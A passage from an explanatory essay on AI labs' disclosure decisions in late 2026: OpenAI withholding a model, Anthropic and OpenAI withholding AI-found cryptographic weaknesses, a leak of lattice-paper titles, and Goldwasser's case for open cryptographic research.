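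Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have made the decision itself, because companies that are further behind have a strong incentive to ignore similar results. The decision does seem sincere, since OpenAI cancelled the launch just before its developer conference and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But an independent check is still needed, and OpenAI could ask an outside evaluator to repeat the failed tests on GPT-6.1 Astra and then run them on its successor, so that the public would know whether the successor still had the faults.

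### Withholding a finding

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld some discoveries that their models had helped to make. While testing unreleased models, each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The companies promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the algorithms, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

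Withholding a finding usually deprives the public of much less than withholding a model does. Millions of people could use a new model for their work, but few need to know how to attack a particular encryption algorithm. A finding is also harder to control once it is public, because nobody can add safeguards to a mathematical method that other people already understand.

The answers to Shevlane and Dafoe's questions favour keeping these methods secret, at least for now. A replacement for the old cryptography already exists, and a bank can install it without knowing how the old cryptography fails, whereas the maker of a faulty program usually needs to understand the flaw to repair it. The warning is therefore more useful to defenders than the methods are. Whether to name the affected algorithms is harder to decide, because security teams could use the names to choose what to replace first,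 but attackers could also use them to choose where to look.

The secret may not last long, because two companies found the weaknesses independently and a third could probably do it too. The statement acknowledges that "American labs are not the only research labs." Both companies have brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, but many other organisations will be slower. Switching also cannot protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored to decrypt later, so there may be a reason to keep the methods secret even after most systems have switched.

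#### The lattice papers

On 30 November, however, Anthropic published another cryptographic discovery, a set of AI-discovered results about structured lattices, the mathematics behind some leading post-quantum schemes. The attack would need a quantum computer, and Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, puts the resources needed to threaten today's systems at "astronomical proportions". Publishing the results therefore gave attackers nothing they could use yet, but let cryptographers start checking them and strengthening systems that people were only beginning to install. According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the weaknesses the companies kept secret concern other algorithms already in use.

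Even the lattice results partly leaked before publication. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that Anthropic had shared them privately in November. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers Anthropic briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title, which is a code computed from the text, so that he could later prove he had known the title. Another person used Gemini and Fable to try plausible titles until one matched, and experts could tell from the title roughly what Anthropic had found.

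Secrecy also encouraged rumours. Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces some of the early alarm to a misreading of remarks by Aaronson, and says people wrongly described encryption as "cracked". Knodel nonetheless thinks responsible communication sometimes means waiting. A short early statement that a problem exists, a remedy is available and details will follow might reduce rumours without helping attackers much.

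#### Who has checked the secret weaknesses

Outsiders have confirmed part of the companies' account. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's cyber agency, as saying the discovery was new and valid but not an immediate threat. His confirmation is better than relying on the companies alone. However, the US National Security Agency briefed the British agency, and both belong to intelligence services that also collect other countries' communications. Those services might prefer a longer silence than the public would. A few independent cryptographers, sworn to secrecy, could check the methods and test the assurance that the new standards are safe.

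The statement sets no date for reconsidering. Mid-2027 would be a natural choice, since both companies expect to have moved their own systems off the old algorithms by then. They could then publish the methods, or explain who still depends on the old algorithms and how much longer those users need.

#### Goldwasser's argument

Shafi Goldwasser, a mathematician at MIT, won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. She supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when people need time to assess and fix the problem. But she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust modern cryptography largely because experts have openly tried to break it for decades, and she doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries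 to one country or a few AI companies. If legitimate researchers slow down, adversaries may find the same weaknesses first.

Her argument is persuasive about looking for weaknesses, because a weakness exists whether or not an honest researcher finds it, but less persuasive about distributing the most capable models. Some adversaries could find these weaknesses unaided, but many would need a model built by someone else. A company can keep studying cryptography while restricting access to its best tools for breaking it.

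The companies cite Goldwasser in defence of their testing, but one of their precautions might block academic cryptographers from doing the adversarial work she values. Both companies are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, because keeping the weaknesses secret would be pointless if a released model could easily rediscover them. The companies could interfere less with academic research by giving vetted cryptographers fuller access, as they already do for some security workers and biologists.
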